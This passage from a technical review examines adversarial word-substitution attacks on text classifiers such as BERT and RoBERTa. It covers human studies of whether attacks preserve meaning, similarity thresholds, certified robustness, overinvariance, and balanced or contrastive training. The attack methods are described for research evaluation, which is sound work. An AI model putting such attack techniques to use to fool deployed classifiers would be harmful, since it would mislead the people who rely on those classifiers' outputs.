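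No such table exists for whole sentences, so g would probably have to be a language model. A language model may give two paraphrases different standard forms, and f may label those forms differently. Ruling this out would require a proof about a much larger network than the original classifier, over the same set of paraphrases that nobody can define. According to the review, financial language also has no agreed standard form.

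The rewriting step can also introduce errors. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) had two language models simplify financial sentences, using three prompts for each model. A rewrite passed if one model scored its meaning as close enough to the original, FinBERT gave it the same sentiment, and a parser could analyse its grammar. The share of rewrites that passed all three tests ranged from 37.9% to 72.2%, depending on the combination of model and prompt.

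The rewrites kept neutral sentiment less reliably than positive or negative sentiment. But some of the rejected rewrites may have been good, because the sentiment FinBERT predicts can change when the meaning doesn't.

For some tasks, rewriting removes information that the classifier needs. A detector of machine-written text, for example, relies on wording, and a paraphrase replaces much of the wording while keeping most of what the document says. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence for such a detector, using 100 human and 100 machine-written documents. The defence scored five paraphrases of each document instead of the original. This reduced the share of pairs in which the detector scored the machine-written document higher than the human one from 95% to 81%. When an attacker had already paraphrased the machine-written documents, the share fell from 96%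 to 77%.

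## Changes inside the perturbation set that alter the human label

Attacks and certificates both assume that every permitted version of a text keeps the original label. Several studies have used human readers to measure how often this assumption fails.

### How readers label attacked reviews

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-based attacks on classifiers of IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and recruited 378 people to judge the results. Each person labelled five altered and five untouched reviews, none longer than 50 words, as positive or negative, and never saw two versions of the same review. Later in the questionnaire, participants rated how well altered reviews kept the meaning of their originals, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes").

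| Attack | Reviews given the original label | Average rating for keeping the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| All attacks | 71.86% | 2.11 |
| Untouched reviews | 88.78% | |

Readers disagreed with the expected label on 28.14% of the attacked reviews and 11.22% of the unaltered ones. Some reviews are ambiguous, some dataset labels are probably wrong, and some participants answer carelessly. These problems affect attacked reviews too, so the attacks account for only the difference, about 17 percentage points. For the IGA attack, readers disagreed on 12.5% of reviews, so the difference is about one point.

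The 17-point drop also differs from the share of reviews whose label changed. Suppose an attack turns a positive review into a clearly negative one, and readers recognise the new label as reliably as they recognised the old one. Agreement with the old label then falls from 88.78% to 11.22% for that review, a drop of 77.56 points, so an average drop of 17 points would mean that about 22% of the reviews had reversed. If the attacks instead made reviews so unclear that readers guessed, agreement would fall to 50% for each affected review, a drop of only 38.78 points, and about 44% of the reviews would be affected. The attacks probably did some of both.

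BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack take their substitutes from masked language models, which can suggest words with the opposite meaning. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BAE changed "bad" to "great" in "resembles a bad high school production of grease". A more favourable prediction after that change is arguably correct.

FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack and uses the kind of synonym list that many certificates are based on. Readers gave the reviews it altered their original label 84.2% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered reviews. But FGA changes at most 20% of the words, while a certificate over the full list covers rewrites that change every word at once. The study also collected only about 210 labels per attack and used a strict significance level of 1%, so it could easily have missed a real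 difference of a few percentage points.

### Substitutes that are not synonyms

Many of the substitutes are not synonyms of the original word in context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS draws from all the lists. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a synonym of "recommend", while "urge" belongs to a different sense, as in recommending that someone stay at home. Only 20.2% of the swaps used a synonym for the sense the original word had in the sentence, and 75.4% used a synonym for another sense.

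The other sources of substitutes did worse. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in counter-fitted embeddings, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms with the right sense, 1.01 with a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. WordNet listed no relation for the remaining 27 or so. The test is strict because a word can be an acceptable substitute without appearing in WordNet's entry, but many of the neighbours had little to do with the original word.

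Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers individual swaps in a short stretch of the surrounding text and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each swap kept the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("Somewhat Agree"). About 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, and only 3% of BAE's were.

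An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is valid. They estimate the chance of this by multiplying the chances for the individual swaps. If 24% of swaps are valid, an attack with two swaps is valid 5.8% of the time and an attack with three swaps is valid 1.4% of the time. Averaged over the numbers of swaps the attacks used, the estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The paper's headline result, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not keep the meaning, comes from these estimates.

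The multiplication assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this overestimates the share of valid attacks, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even if each is acceptable alone. But valid swaps might also cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimate too low. Even in the extreme case, where each text's swaps are all valid or all invalid, only about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

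This seems to contradict the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which readers gave TextFooler's reviews the original label almost as often as they did unaltered ones. The two studies used different texts and models, but the main reason is probably that they measured different things. A swap can damage the meaning of a sentence without changing its label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of TextFooler changing "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". Few people would write that, but it doesn't read as a complaint. Swaps are even less likely to change the label when the task is to sort news by topic, as with the texts Chiang and Lee studied, because a report on a football match is still about sport if "urge" replaces "recommend".

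### Setting the threshold by human judgement

Many attacks use similarity thresholds for words or whole sentences to exclude bad substitutes. Morris and colleagues tested whether the usual thresholds are high enough.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed an average of 4 ("Agree") as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. They also ran a grammar checker, which detected new errors in 38% of the altered texts. Earlier studies had reported better ratings, but Morris and colleagues point out that raters were often asked only whether two texts were similar, and two long reviews that differ in three words are similar even if those words reverse the verdict.

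They then looked for thresholds at which people would agree that the meaning was the same, and arrived at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. TextFooler had required only 0.5 for words. With the new thresholds and the grammar checker in place, the attack's average rating for keeping the meaning rose to about 4, and its success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Texts | Success with original thresholds | Success with stricter thresholds |
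|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold caused most of this drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other checks, the success rate on these three collections rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it only to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar checker changed it by about one point.

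Chiang and Lee's experiments help explain why the sentence threshold is weaker. They replaced words in news articles with synonyms or with opposites, and the sentence embeddings moved nearly the same distance in both cases. The similarity between sentence embeddings depends mainly on how many words the sentences share, so "This is a bad film that never drags" would probably score as very similar to "This is a good film that never drags". Counter-fitted word embeddings are designed to separate synonyms from opposites and do so almost perfectly, but they are poor at separating the right sense of a word from a wrong one.

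The grammar checker also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct texts, and the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. Different forms of the same word also have very similar embeddings, so many of the swaps that survive in the stricter attack are ungrammatical.

No threshold cleanly separates good swaps from bad ones. Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted many swaps well below 0.9 and 0.98, so the stricter attack also misses valid changes. But they also found that adding even a loose word threshold of 0.5 to PWWS, which had none, cut its success rate on news topics from 65% to 16%.

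Thresholds can also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than the genetic attack, but Morris and colleagues found that the genetic attack's search was better when both attacks ran under the same constraints. TextFooler's rate was higher because it searched a larger set with more bad substitutes.

The same choice affects certificates. Morris and colleagues report that the genetic attack uses a word threshold of 0.75, and synonym lists for certification usually follow that attack's recipe. Lists that matched human judgement would therefore probably be shorter. A shorter list makes a certificate easier to obtain, but the certificate covers fewer rewordings, including fewer that keep the meaning.

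### The same facts in a different tone

A substitute word can be a real synonym, in the right sense, and still change the label. "An unhurried film that runs for three hours" and "A slow film that runs for three hours" describe the same pace and length. But most readers would take "unhurried" as mild praise and "slow" as a complaint, so the correct sentiment label changes from positive to negative.

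This rewrite keeps the factual claims about the film but changes the writer's attitude, so whether it keeps the meaning depends on whether "meaning" includes attitude. Someone who checks rewrites for a sentiment classifier has to ask about attitude, because they would accept "slow" if they asked only about facts.

Language models can make this kind of change to whole articles. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone and told it not to change any facts. An expert compared ten rewrites of each kind with the originals. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound worse. With only ten rewrites of each kind, even a perfect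 result is compatible with a true rate of about 75%.

The researchers in this study attacked a fake-news detector, for which the correct label depends on the facts and not on the tone. They made real articles more negative and fake ones more positive. This lowered a RoBERTa detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 81 to 60 on articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. If the facts are unchanged, the resulting label changes are errors. For a sentiment classifier, changing the label on the same rewrite could be correct. Even for the fake-news detector, some labels are doubtful, since a real article with an altered quotation is no longer entirely real.

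Language models can change a text's tone when they paraphrase it, even without being told to. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had language models paraphrase true and false items about COVID-19, then used a sentiment model to score each original and its paraphrase. They subtracted each text's negative score from its positive score to get a value between −1 and 1. The original and paraphrase differed by more than 1 for 0.45% of GPT's paraphrases, which means one value was positive and the other negative. They differed by more than 0.5 for 6.86%.

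Many of these paraphrases had a high BERTScore, a standard similarity measure that compares the embeddings of the words in two texts. Das and Dodge say that a difference above 0.5 in sentiment score probably means the sentiment has flipped, but it could also be a drop from 0.9 to 0.3, with both texts still positive. The sentiment scores also come from a classifier that can score paraphrases wrongly, so some of the measured shifts may be errors. Only human readers could tell these errors from real changes of tone.

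### When readers disagree

Some viewers like slow films and may not read "slow" as criticism, so a text that calls a film "slow" may have no single human label. Attacks are likely to find such texts because they search for words that weaken the evidence for the original label.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) deals with this by keeping an altered text only if at least four of five annotators choose the original label. Only about 10% of the generated texts passed the filters, but this figure doesn't measure validity alone, because the filters also removed texts that failed to fool other models. Even unaltered texts can fail the four-vote rule. If each reader independently gave an ordinary review its expected label 88.78% of the time, the rate in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, about one in ten reviews would get fewer than four votes for that label.

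Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov use a more lenient rule in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Five annotators rate from 1 to 4 how far they agree that two sentences have the same meaning, and the pair passes if the average is at least 2.5. A pair rated 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 passes, although two annotators disagree that the meaning is the same. Even so, Herel and colleagues conclude that up to 70% of the adversarial examples from some attacks should be discarded.

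The figure for valid attacks therefore depends on the voting rule as well as the attack. When readers disagree about a text's label, a changed prediction is weak evidence of an error, and an unchanged one is weak evidence of robustness.

### Automatic validity checks

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for programs to replace them. Herel and colleagues argue that sentence encoders fail because their training, like GloVe's, puts opposites close together. They instead average the embeddings from seven small classifiers, each trained on labelled data such as reviews or emotions. These classifiers had to learn to separate "This movie is so good" from "This movie is so bad". When attacks used this check instead of earlier encoders, they produced between 1.2 and 5.1 times as many successes that human readers accepted.

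However, this check can discard some of the errors the search was meant to find. If the small classifiers make the same mistake as the classifier under attack, they will treat a harmless rewrite as a change of meaning and reject it.

Another approach uses a model to check whether each text entails the other. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies this test to reworded questions that make a language model give unsupported answers. With cosine thresholds between 0.75 and 0.85, the attack on one small model always succeeded before the test, but the test rejected 86% to 93% of the successes. At a threshold of 0.99, the attack succeeded less often and a much larger share of its successes passed the test. Mutual entailment is stricter than cosine similarity, but it concerns facts, so it might well accept "slow" as a replacement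 for "unhurried".

Comparing whole texts can also miss a change to one sentence that alters the label. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers without changing what the texts say. In manual scoring, only 11% of the altered texts kept their meaning, far below the automatic score. About a quarter of the changes in a sample the team inspected reversed a statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". The texts averaged six sentences, so one reversed sentence could leave most of the content intact and still make a false claim true.

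Language models can also act as judges. Tahmasebi and colleagues asked the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whether each pair of articles contained the same facts. Its agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They consider this promising but not good enough to replace people. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

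For some tasks, people agree with each other no more than they agree with a model. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compares judgements of whether a chatbot gave in to a user's arguments. On the same 30 answers, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and a language model. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators judged the sentiment and emotions of short texts, and agreed with each other and with a language model 70% to 80% of the time. The annotators could see the model's labels at first, which might have influenced them, but agreement fell only slightly when they worked without the labels.

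High disagreement among people makes a judge look acceptable if it is as good as a typical annotator, but such a judge still gets many individual texts wrong. An attack that tries thousands of candidates will tend to find the ones that fool both the judge and the classifier.

To decide whether a rewrite has changed the sentiment label, the judge has to label the rewrite. A judge that could do this reliably could also serve as the classifier. There are still reasons to keep the two separate. The judge's task is easier because the judge is given the original text and its label, and the judge may be too slow or expensive to run on every incoming text.

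### Effects on attack results and certificates

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews correctly, and an attack changes its output on 85 of them, so its accuracy under attack is 15%. If readers find that the human label also changed in 20 of the 85 altered reviews, the attack has demonstrated only 65 errors. Accuracy under attack is then no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy, which could be as high as 35% if we count only versions that keep the label. The classifier's robustness on the other 20 reviews is unknown, though a longer search might find versions of some of them that keep the label and still change the output.

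Certified accuracy is still a valid lower bound on accuracy over the texts in B(x) that really have the original label. If a classifier outputs the original label for every text in B(x), it is also correct on this smaller set.

If a positive review calls a three-hour film "unhurried" and the synonym list allows "slow" as a replacement, a certificate for that review guarantees that the classifier will also label the "slow" version positive, which is wrong. Training for such certificates even rewards the classifier for ignoring the difference between the two words.

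Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the synonym lists used in practice allow swaps that change the human label. They made a single swap from the lists of Jia and colleagues in each of 100 short film reviews, then asked three annotators for the sentiment of each version. The majority sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original reviews and for 71% of the reviews they had first altered to make the classifier more sensitive to the swap.

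Some of these changes must come from ordinary disagreement between readers. The researchers also picked the pair of words that the classifier scored most differently, so the swaps are not typical. But a certificate covers every listed swap, alone or in combination, so if even one combination changes the human label of a review, the certificate guarantees an error.

Classifiers can still fail on reworded text. Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest, but the stricter attack by Morris and colleagues succeeded on 5% to 14% of reviews, and its thresholds excluded some valid swaps. In one surviving example, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's output. The new sentence is slightly odd, but it gives the same advice about the film.

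Models also fail on texts that human annotators have approved. ELECTRA, a transformer, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary versions of the tasks in *Adversarial GLUE* and 41.69 on the adversarial versions. The benchmark selects texts that fool several models, so these scores don't measure how common such failures are. They do show that the failures remain after careful filtering and that different models share them.

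How many changed predictions count as errors depends mostly on whether a rewrite has to keep the meaning or only the label. A company that wants consistent results on well-written reviews can require rewrites to keep the meaning, and by that standard TextFooler's success rate greatly exaggerates the problem. A forum that filters abuse has to go by the label, because an insult can still be abusive after clumsy rewording changes its meaning.

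## Why a larger perturbation set makes a classifier ignore real changes

A certificate for two word edits leaves out nearly every paraphrase. Researchers could cover more of the rewrites that keep the meaning by lengthening the synonym lists or raising the edit limit, but the larger set would also include more texts that humans label differently, and the sets around different texts would begin to overlap. Both effects push the classifier towards ignoring changes that matter to readers.

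### If every text had a certificate

Suppose each perturbation set B(x) contains x, and a classifier f has a certificate at every possible text x, so its output is constant on each B(x). If B(x) and B(x′) share a text t, then f(x) = f(t) = f(x′). The same argument applies at each overlap, so f must give the same output to any two texts connected by a chain of overlapping sets, however different the texts are.

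Under edit distance, a series of single-word edits connects any two texts. Deleting one word at a time turns "This is a good film that never drags" into an empty text, and inserting one word at a time turns the empty text into any other. A classifier certified at every text against single-word edits would therefore have to give every text the same output. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove more generally that if a classifier has at least two outputs and an attacker may change at least one feature, some inputs cannot have a certificate.

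Even synonym lists, which link a word only to words of similar meaning, can connect opposites through a chain of synonyms. In *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives*, Kamps, Marx and colleagues found that four steps lead from "good" to "bad" in the hand-built WordNet: good, sound, heavy, big, bad. Each neighbouring pair shares a sense, but the shared sense changes along the way. WordNet gave "good" 25 senses and "bad" 14. Chains of synonyms joined 5,427 adjectives, a quarter of all those in WordNet, into a single group.

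The lists behind many certificates have the same problem, even though they come from embeddings designed to keep opposites apart. In the lists of Jia and colleagues, chains of neighbours connect 19,122 words into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier with a certificate at every text would have to give the same output to any two reviews that differ only in which words from this group they use. It could not respond to whether the reviewer called the film excellent or terrible, though it could still respond to the review's length or to words with no neighbours.

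These chains leave out the language-model filter that Jia and colleagues apply in testing, which would break some of them.

### Certificates at some texts only

Certified classifiers can still tell good reviews from bad ones because they don't need a certificate at every text. Certified accuracy is measured only on test texts, and a chain of rewrites from a positive review to a negative one runs mostly through texts outside the test set. Somewhere along the chain, the classifier's output changes from one text to the next. If each of those two texts is in the other's perturbation set, neither can be certified.

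Izza and Marques-Silva go further and call efforts to certify robustness futile, because their definition of robustness requires a guarantee at every input. A certificate for one review still holds for that review's perturbation set, whatever happens at other inputs. But they are right that certifying a sample of inputs doesn't establish robustness outside the sample.

The chain argument also limits which pairs of texts can both have certificates. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that if two inputs have certificates of radius ε and different outputs, the distance between them must exceed 2ε. If two texts with different labels are at most 2r word edits apart, some text lies within r edits of both, and certificates of radius r for both would require that text to have two different labels.

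CERT-ED, the random-deletion method, reached a median certified radius of six edits on spam detection. If one message is certified as spam at that radius and another as legitimate, they must be at least 13 edits apart. At a radius of 50, they must be at least 101 edits apart, but a spammer could turn an ordinary message into spam with far fewer edits.

Longer synonym lists cause similar conflicts. If "fair" were on the lists for both "good" and "poor", the reviews "This is a good film that never drags" and "This is a poor film that never drags" could both be rewritten as "This is a fair film that never drags". At most one of the two reviews could then have a correct certificate.

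Leino and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the classifier abstain. Their image classifiers compute how much each class's score could change within a distance ε of the input, and abstain if another class could score higher than the top one. This leaves a band of inputs without an answer between the classes, so the classifier never assigns different classes to two inputs within a chosen distance of each other.

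The band may contain few images that anyone would submit, but it would contain reviews that express ordinary opinions. Even with a distance of one word edit, the classifier would have to abstain on or mislabel at least one of the two versions of the constructed review, the positive one with "good" and the negative one with "bad".

### No radius avoids both errors

The conflict arises because "good" and "bad" are so close in edit distance. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance misaligned with the human label, and show that no certified radius is satisfactory under it. Let r* be the smallest number of edits that changes the human label. If the certified radius is smaller than r*, the certificate doesn't cover harmless rewrites beyond that radius, and the classifier may wrongly change its prediction on them (an oversensitivity error). If the radius is r* or more, the certificate guarantees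 that the classifier keeps its prediction on some text whose human label has changed (an overinvariance error).

For the constructed review, r* is one and the "Well-made" paraphrase is eight edits away, so every radius from one to seven includes a real change in meaning and excludes that paraphrase.

Enlarging the set does harm only if some of the new texts have a different human label. Raising the radius enough to reach the "Well-made" sentence also brings in texts with the opposite label. An engineer could avoid this by adding that sentence to B(x) by hand.

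Tramèr and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their program changed test images, within a fixed limit, to make each one more like the most similar training image of a different digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, most people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

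One of the classifiers in the study was proven to have an accuracy of at least 87% under this budget. Consistent with the proof, it gave the original label to 96% of the program's images. But it agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is mathematically valid, but it assumes that the original label is correct for every image within the budget.

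Robust training made overinvariance errors more common. On images whose human label had changed within a perturbation budget of 0.3, an ordinary network's output matched the new label 33% of the time, while the output of a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. A network trained on changes of up to 0.2 also did worse than an ordinary one on changes of 0.3 or more, which were outside its training budget. If text classifiers behave the same way, training them on a small perturbation set could also cause overinvariance errors outside that set.

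Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because the test data contain few similar images with different labels. A classifier can ignore the differences between such images and still score well by relying on other clues. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, although people don't recognise an 8 that way. Collections of reviews probably lack such pairs too, since hardly anyone writes two reviews that differ only in "good" and "bad".

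### Synonyms and opposites in sentence pairs

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the same trade-off in text. Their main task was language inference, which means classifying whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, BERT correctly classified "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" as following from a sentence about employers who are still driving. When "employee" replaced "Employers", the second sentence no longer followed, but BERT gave the same label with 99.5% confidence.

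Chen and colleagues used two attacks. The synonym attack can replace any number of words and succeeds if the output changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite from WordNet and succeeds if the output does not change. They compared ordinary training with A2T, which trains on word swaps chosen to raise the loss, and with SAFER's training on random synonym swaps. The last row of the table shows their own method.

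| Training | BERT, synonym attack | BERT, antonym attack | RoBERTa, synonym attack | RoBERTa, antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER training made both networks much harder to attack with synonyms, but it also raised the antonym attack's success rate by about 6 percentage points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Accuracy on unaltered sentence pairs fell by less than two points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of the change.

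The result was similar for detecting duplicate questions. For BERT, SAFER training raised the antonym attack's success rate from 44.9% to 50.1%. Chen and colleagues also tried adding or removing a negation, such as changing "can" to "can't". SAFER training increased errors on these edits for question pairs but had no significant effect for language inference.

A2T brought a little over half of SAFER's gain against synonyms and changed the antonym results by only about a point. It therefore seems possible to make a classifier somewhat more robust to synonyms without making it more overinvariant. A2T may do less damage because it checks each substitute and attacks only some of the training texts, while SAFER makes random swaps throughout. But the A2T figures seem to come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

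The quality of the synonym lists may explain part of SAFER's result. Chen and colleagues took their synonyms from GloVe embeddings, which often place opposites close together. If they didn't correct for this, some of the "synonyms" were opposites, and training directly taught the networks to ignore the change from a word to its opposite.

The antonym attack also counts an unchanged output as a success when the antonym leaves the correct label the same. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Replacing "great" with "bad" doesn't change the advice, so a conclusion about outdoor activities still follows. The true error rates are therefore lower than those in the table, and some of the increase under SAFER may be correct answers.

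### Training on both kinds of change

Balanced adversarial training gives the network a synonym version and an antonym version of each training text. Let d(x, s) be the distance between the network's representations of the original x and the synonym version s, and d(x, a) the distance between those of x and the antonym version a. The version of the method in the table adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

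max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a))

Chen and colleagues set the margin m to 1, and their distances run from 0 to 1. If the synonym version is 0.2 from the original and the antonym version is 0.3 from it, the penalty is 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9. Training lowers the penalty by moving the synonym version closer to the original and the antonym version further away.

Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced the antonym attack's success rate on BERT from 57.5% to 34.3% and the synonym attack's from 36.6% to 25.7%. However, the synonym attack still succeeded more than twice as often as it did after SAFER training.

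The method works by adding information about which small changes matter, which the synonym lists lack. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a similar benefit for images if the network trains on both kinds of change at the same time rather than one after the other.

### Tests on sentiment

These results may not carry over to sentiment. In language inference, the label depends on the relation between two sentences, so changing almost any important word in either one can change the label. In a long review, the writer's opinion appears in many places, and replacing one word with its opposite seldom reverses it, so an unchanged output would usually be correct. Sentiment classifiers are also trained on thousands of examples of the difference between "good" and "bad", which could make that difference harder to train away.

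Chen and colleagues chose sentence pairs because antonyms were likely to change their labels, and they list this choice as a limitation. They also tried a classifier of toxic comments, but the attack that added toxic words already succeeded almost every time, so they could not measure an increase.

A fair test on sentiment needs changes written by people. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowdworkers revised IMDB film reviews to reverse their sentiment. One common type of edit changed the rating. Even a one-word edit limit permits this, for example by changing "2 out of 10" to "9 out of 10".

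In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to write contrast sets for ten collections of test data. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of a test text, close to the original but usually with a different human label. The experts wrote them without looking at any classifier's output, so that the texts wouldn't just reflect one model's weaknesses. A classifier is consistent on a contrast set if it labels the original and all the edited versions correctly.

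The researchers edited 488 IMDB reviews. A BERT classifier was 93.8% accurate on the original test and 84.2% accurate on the edited reviews, and it labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of cases. When the researchers labelled samples that their colleagues had edited, they scored 94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edited versions, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people as the originals. BERT had no robustness training here, so some overinvariance exists even without it.

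A classifier with high consistency may still miss some real changes, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues doubt that a program could write the rest, since a program that can reliably edit a text to reverse its label would usually have to be able to do the classification task already.

Large language models may now manage this for clear cases. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), GPT-4 reversed the sentiment of messages by changing words, tone and emoji. Two versions of GPT-4 then labelled the altered messages with F1 scores of 0.98, while smaller open models did much worse. But because GPT-4 wrote the alterations, they may have been easier for models of the same family to label.

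*CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) tested whether robust training makes sentiment classifiers worse on contrast sets. It used FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that shifts word embeddings, and measured accuracy both on reviews altered by TextFooler and on the edited reviews from Gardner and colleagues.

| Classifier | Training | Reviews altered by TextFooler | Reviews edited to reverse the sentiment |
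|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| BERT | FreeLB | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| RoBERTa | FreeLB | 95.2% | 92.6% |

The changes are in the direction expected from the trade-off, both here and on a language inference task. But on 488 reviews, BERT's loss of 2.1 points is about ten reviews, and RoBERTa's loss of 0.4 points is about two. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the evidence for sentiment is much weaker than that for sentence pairs.

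After FreeLB training, BERT misclassified some reviews that it had previously got right. One of them recalls the Muppets fondly but complains that this film makes the writer dizzy. Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest that the robust classifier treated the few negative remarks as noise among the positive ones. That would be a reasonable way to resist word swaps, but it fails when a few remarks determine the review's overall sentiment.

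The edits in a contrast set can also be much larger than those a certificate covers. In one example, "promising" becomes "perfect", "copious" becomes "hilarious", and several other phrases change. A classifier certified against two word edits can still label such a review correctly. Contrast sets therefore mostly test whether overinvariance spreads beyond the perturbation set, as it did for the handwritten digits.

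*CLINE* proposes a way of training on synonyms and opposites together. The method raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited film reviews from 93.0% to 93.9% and on the TextFooler reviews from 93.9% to 94.7%. These gains are also small, but the improvement was clearer on a task of judging whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, where the share of consistent contrast sets rose from 65.0% to 72.2%.

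This kind of training can teach a classifier to respond to "bad" and ignore harmless synonyms, but it can't fix a badly chosen certificate. If B(x) contains both "This is a good film that never drags" and "This is a bad film that never drags", a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have a certificate for either. Its certified accuracy for that perturbation set will therefore fall as it gets better at telling such sentences apart.

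## Certifying a region of embedding space

Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so some researchers draw a region around a text's embedding and try to prove that the classifier's output is the same throughout it. If distance between embeddings followed meaning instead of wording, the region around "This is a good film that never drags" could include "Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish" and leave out "This is a bad film that never drags".

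### The largest safe ball

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, applied this idea to word embeddings. Let x be the list of embeddings for the words of a text. The maximal safe radius is

the largest ε such that f(z) = f(x) for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

where z differs from x only at the words the researcher allows to change. It is the distance from the text to the nearest point where the classifier's output changes.

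Computing the maximal safe radius exactly is NP-hard, so La Malfa and colleagues bound it from both sides. For the lower bound, they pass linear bounds through the network and find the largest ball they can certify. For the upper bound, they replace words with neighbours of a suitable part of speech until the output changes. This gives an upper bound because the distance to any text that changes the output is at least the maximal safe radius.

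The two bounds were often far apart. On short sentences from film reviews, with GloVe embeddings of 50 numbers per word, the lower bound for one-word changes averaged 0.7% of the diameter of the embedding space, and the upper bound averaged 64.6%. The upper average is inflated because it uses the full diameter wherever the search found no successful substitute. The certified radius also varied with the size of the embedding. With embeddings learned for the task, it averaged 27.8% of the diameter at five numbers per word and 0.2% at a hundred.

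For some words in longer film reviews, the certified radius exceeded the diameter of the embedding space. Any word could then replace the original without changing the output, so the certificate needed no synonym list. That may be desirable in a long review, but in the one-line review, the same guarantee for "good" would require the classifier to give the same output when "bad" replaced it.

A smaller ball avoids this only if "bad" is farther from "good" than the real synonyms are, and in GloVe it often isn't. A ball of any size also excludes every paraphrase of a different length.

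### A region for whole sentences

A sentence encoder removes the restriction on length. It turns a text of any length into a single point, a list with a fixed number of entries, so two sentences with no words in common can be neighbours. Casadio and colleagues built a pipeline around such encoders:

1. A program generates altered versions of a sentence.
2. The encoder turns the original and the altered versions into points.
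3. A program draws a region around the points.
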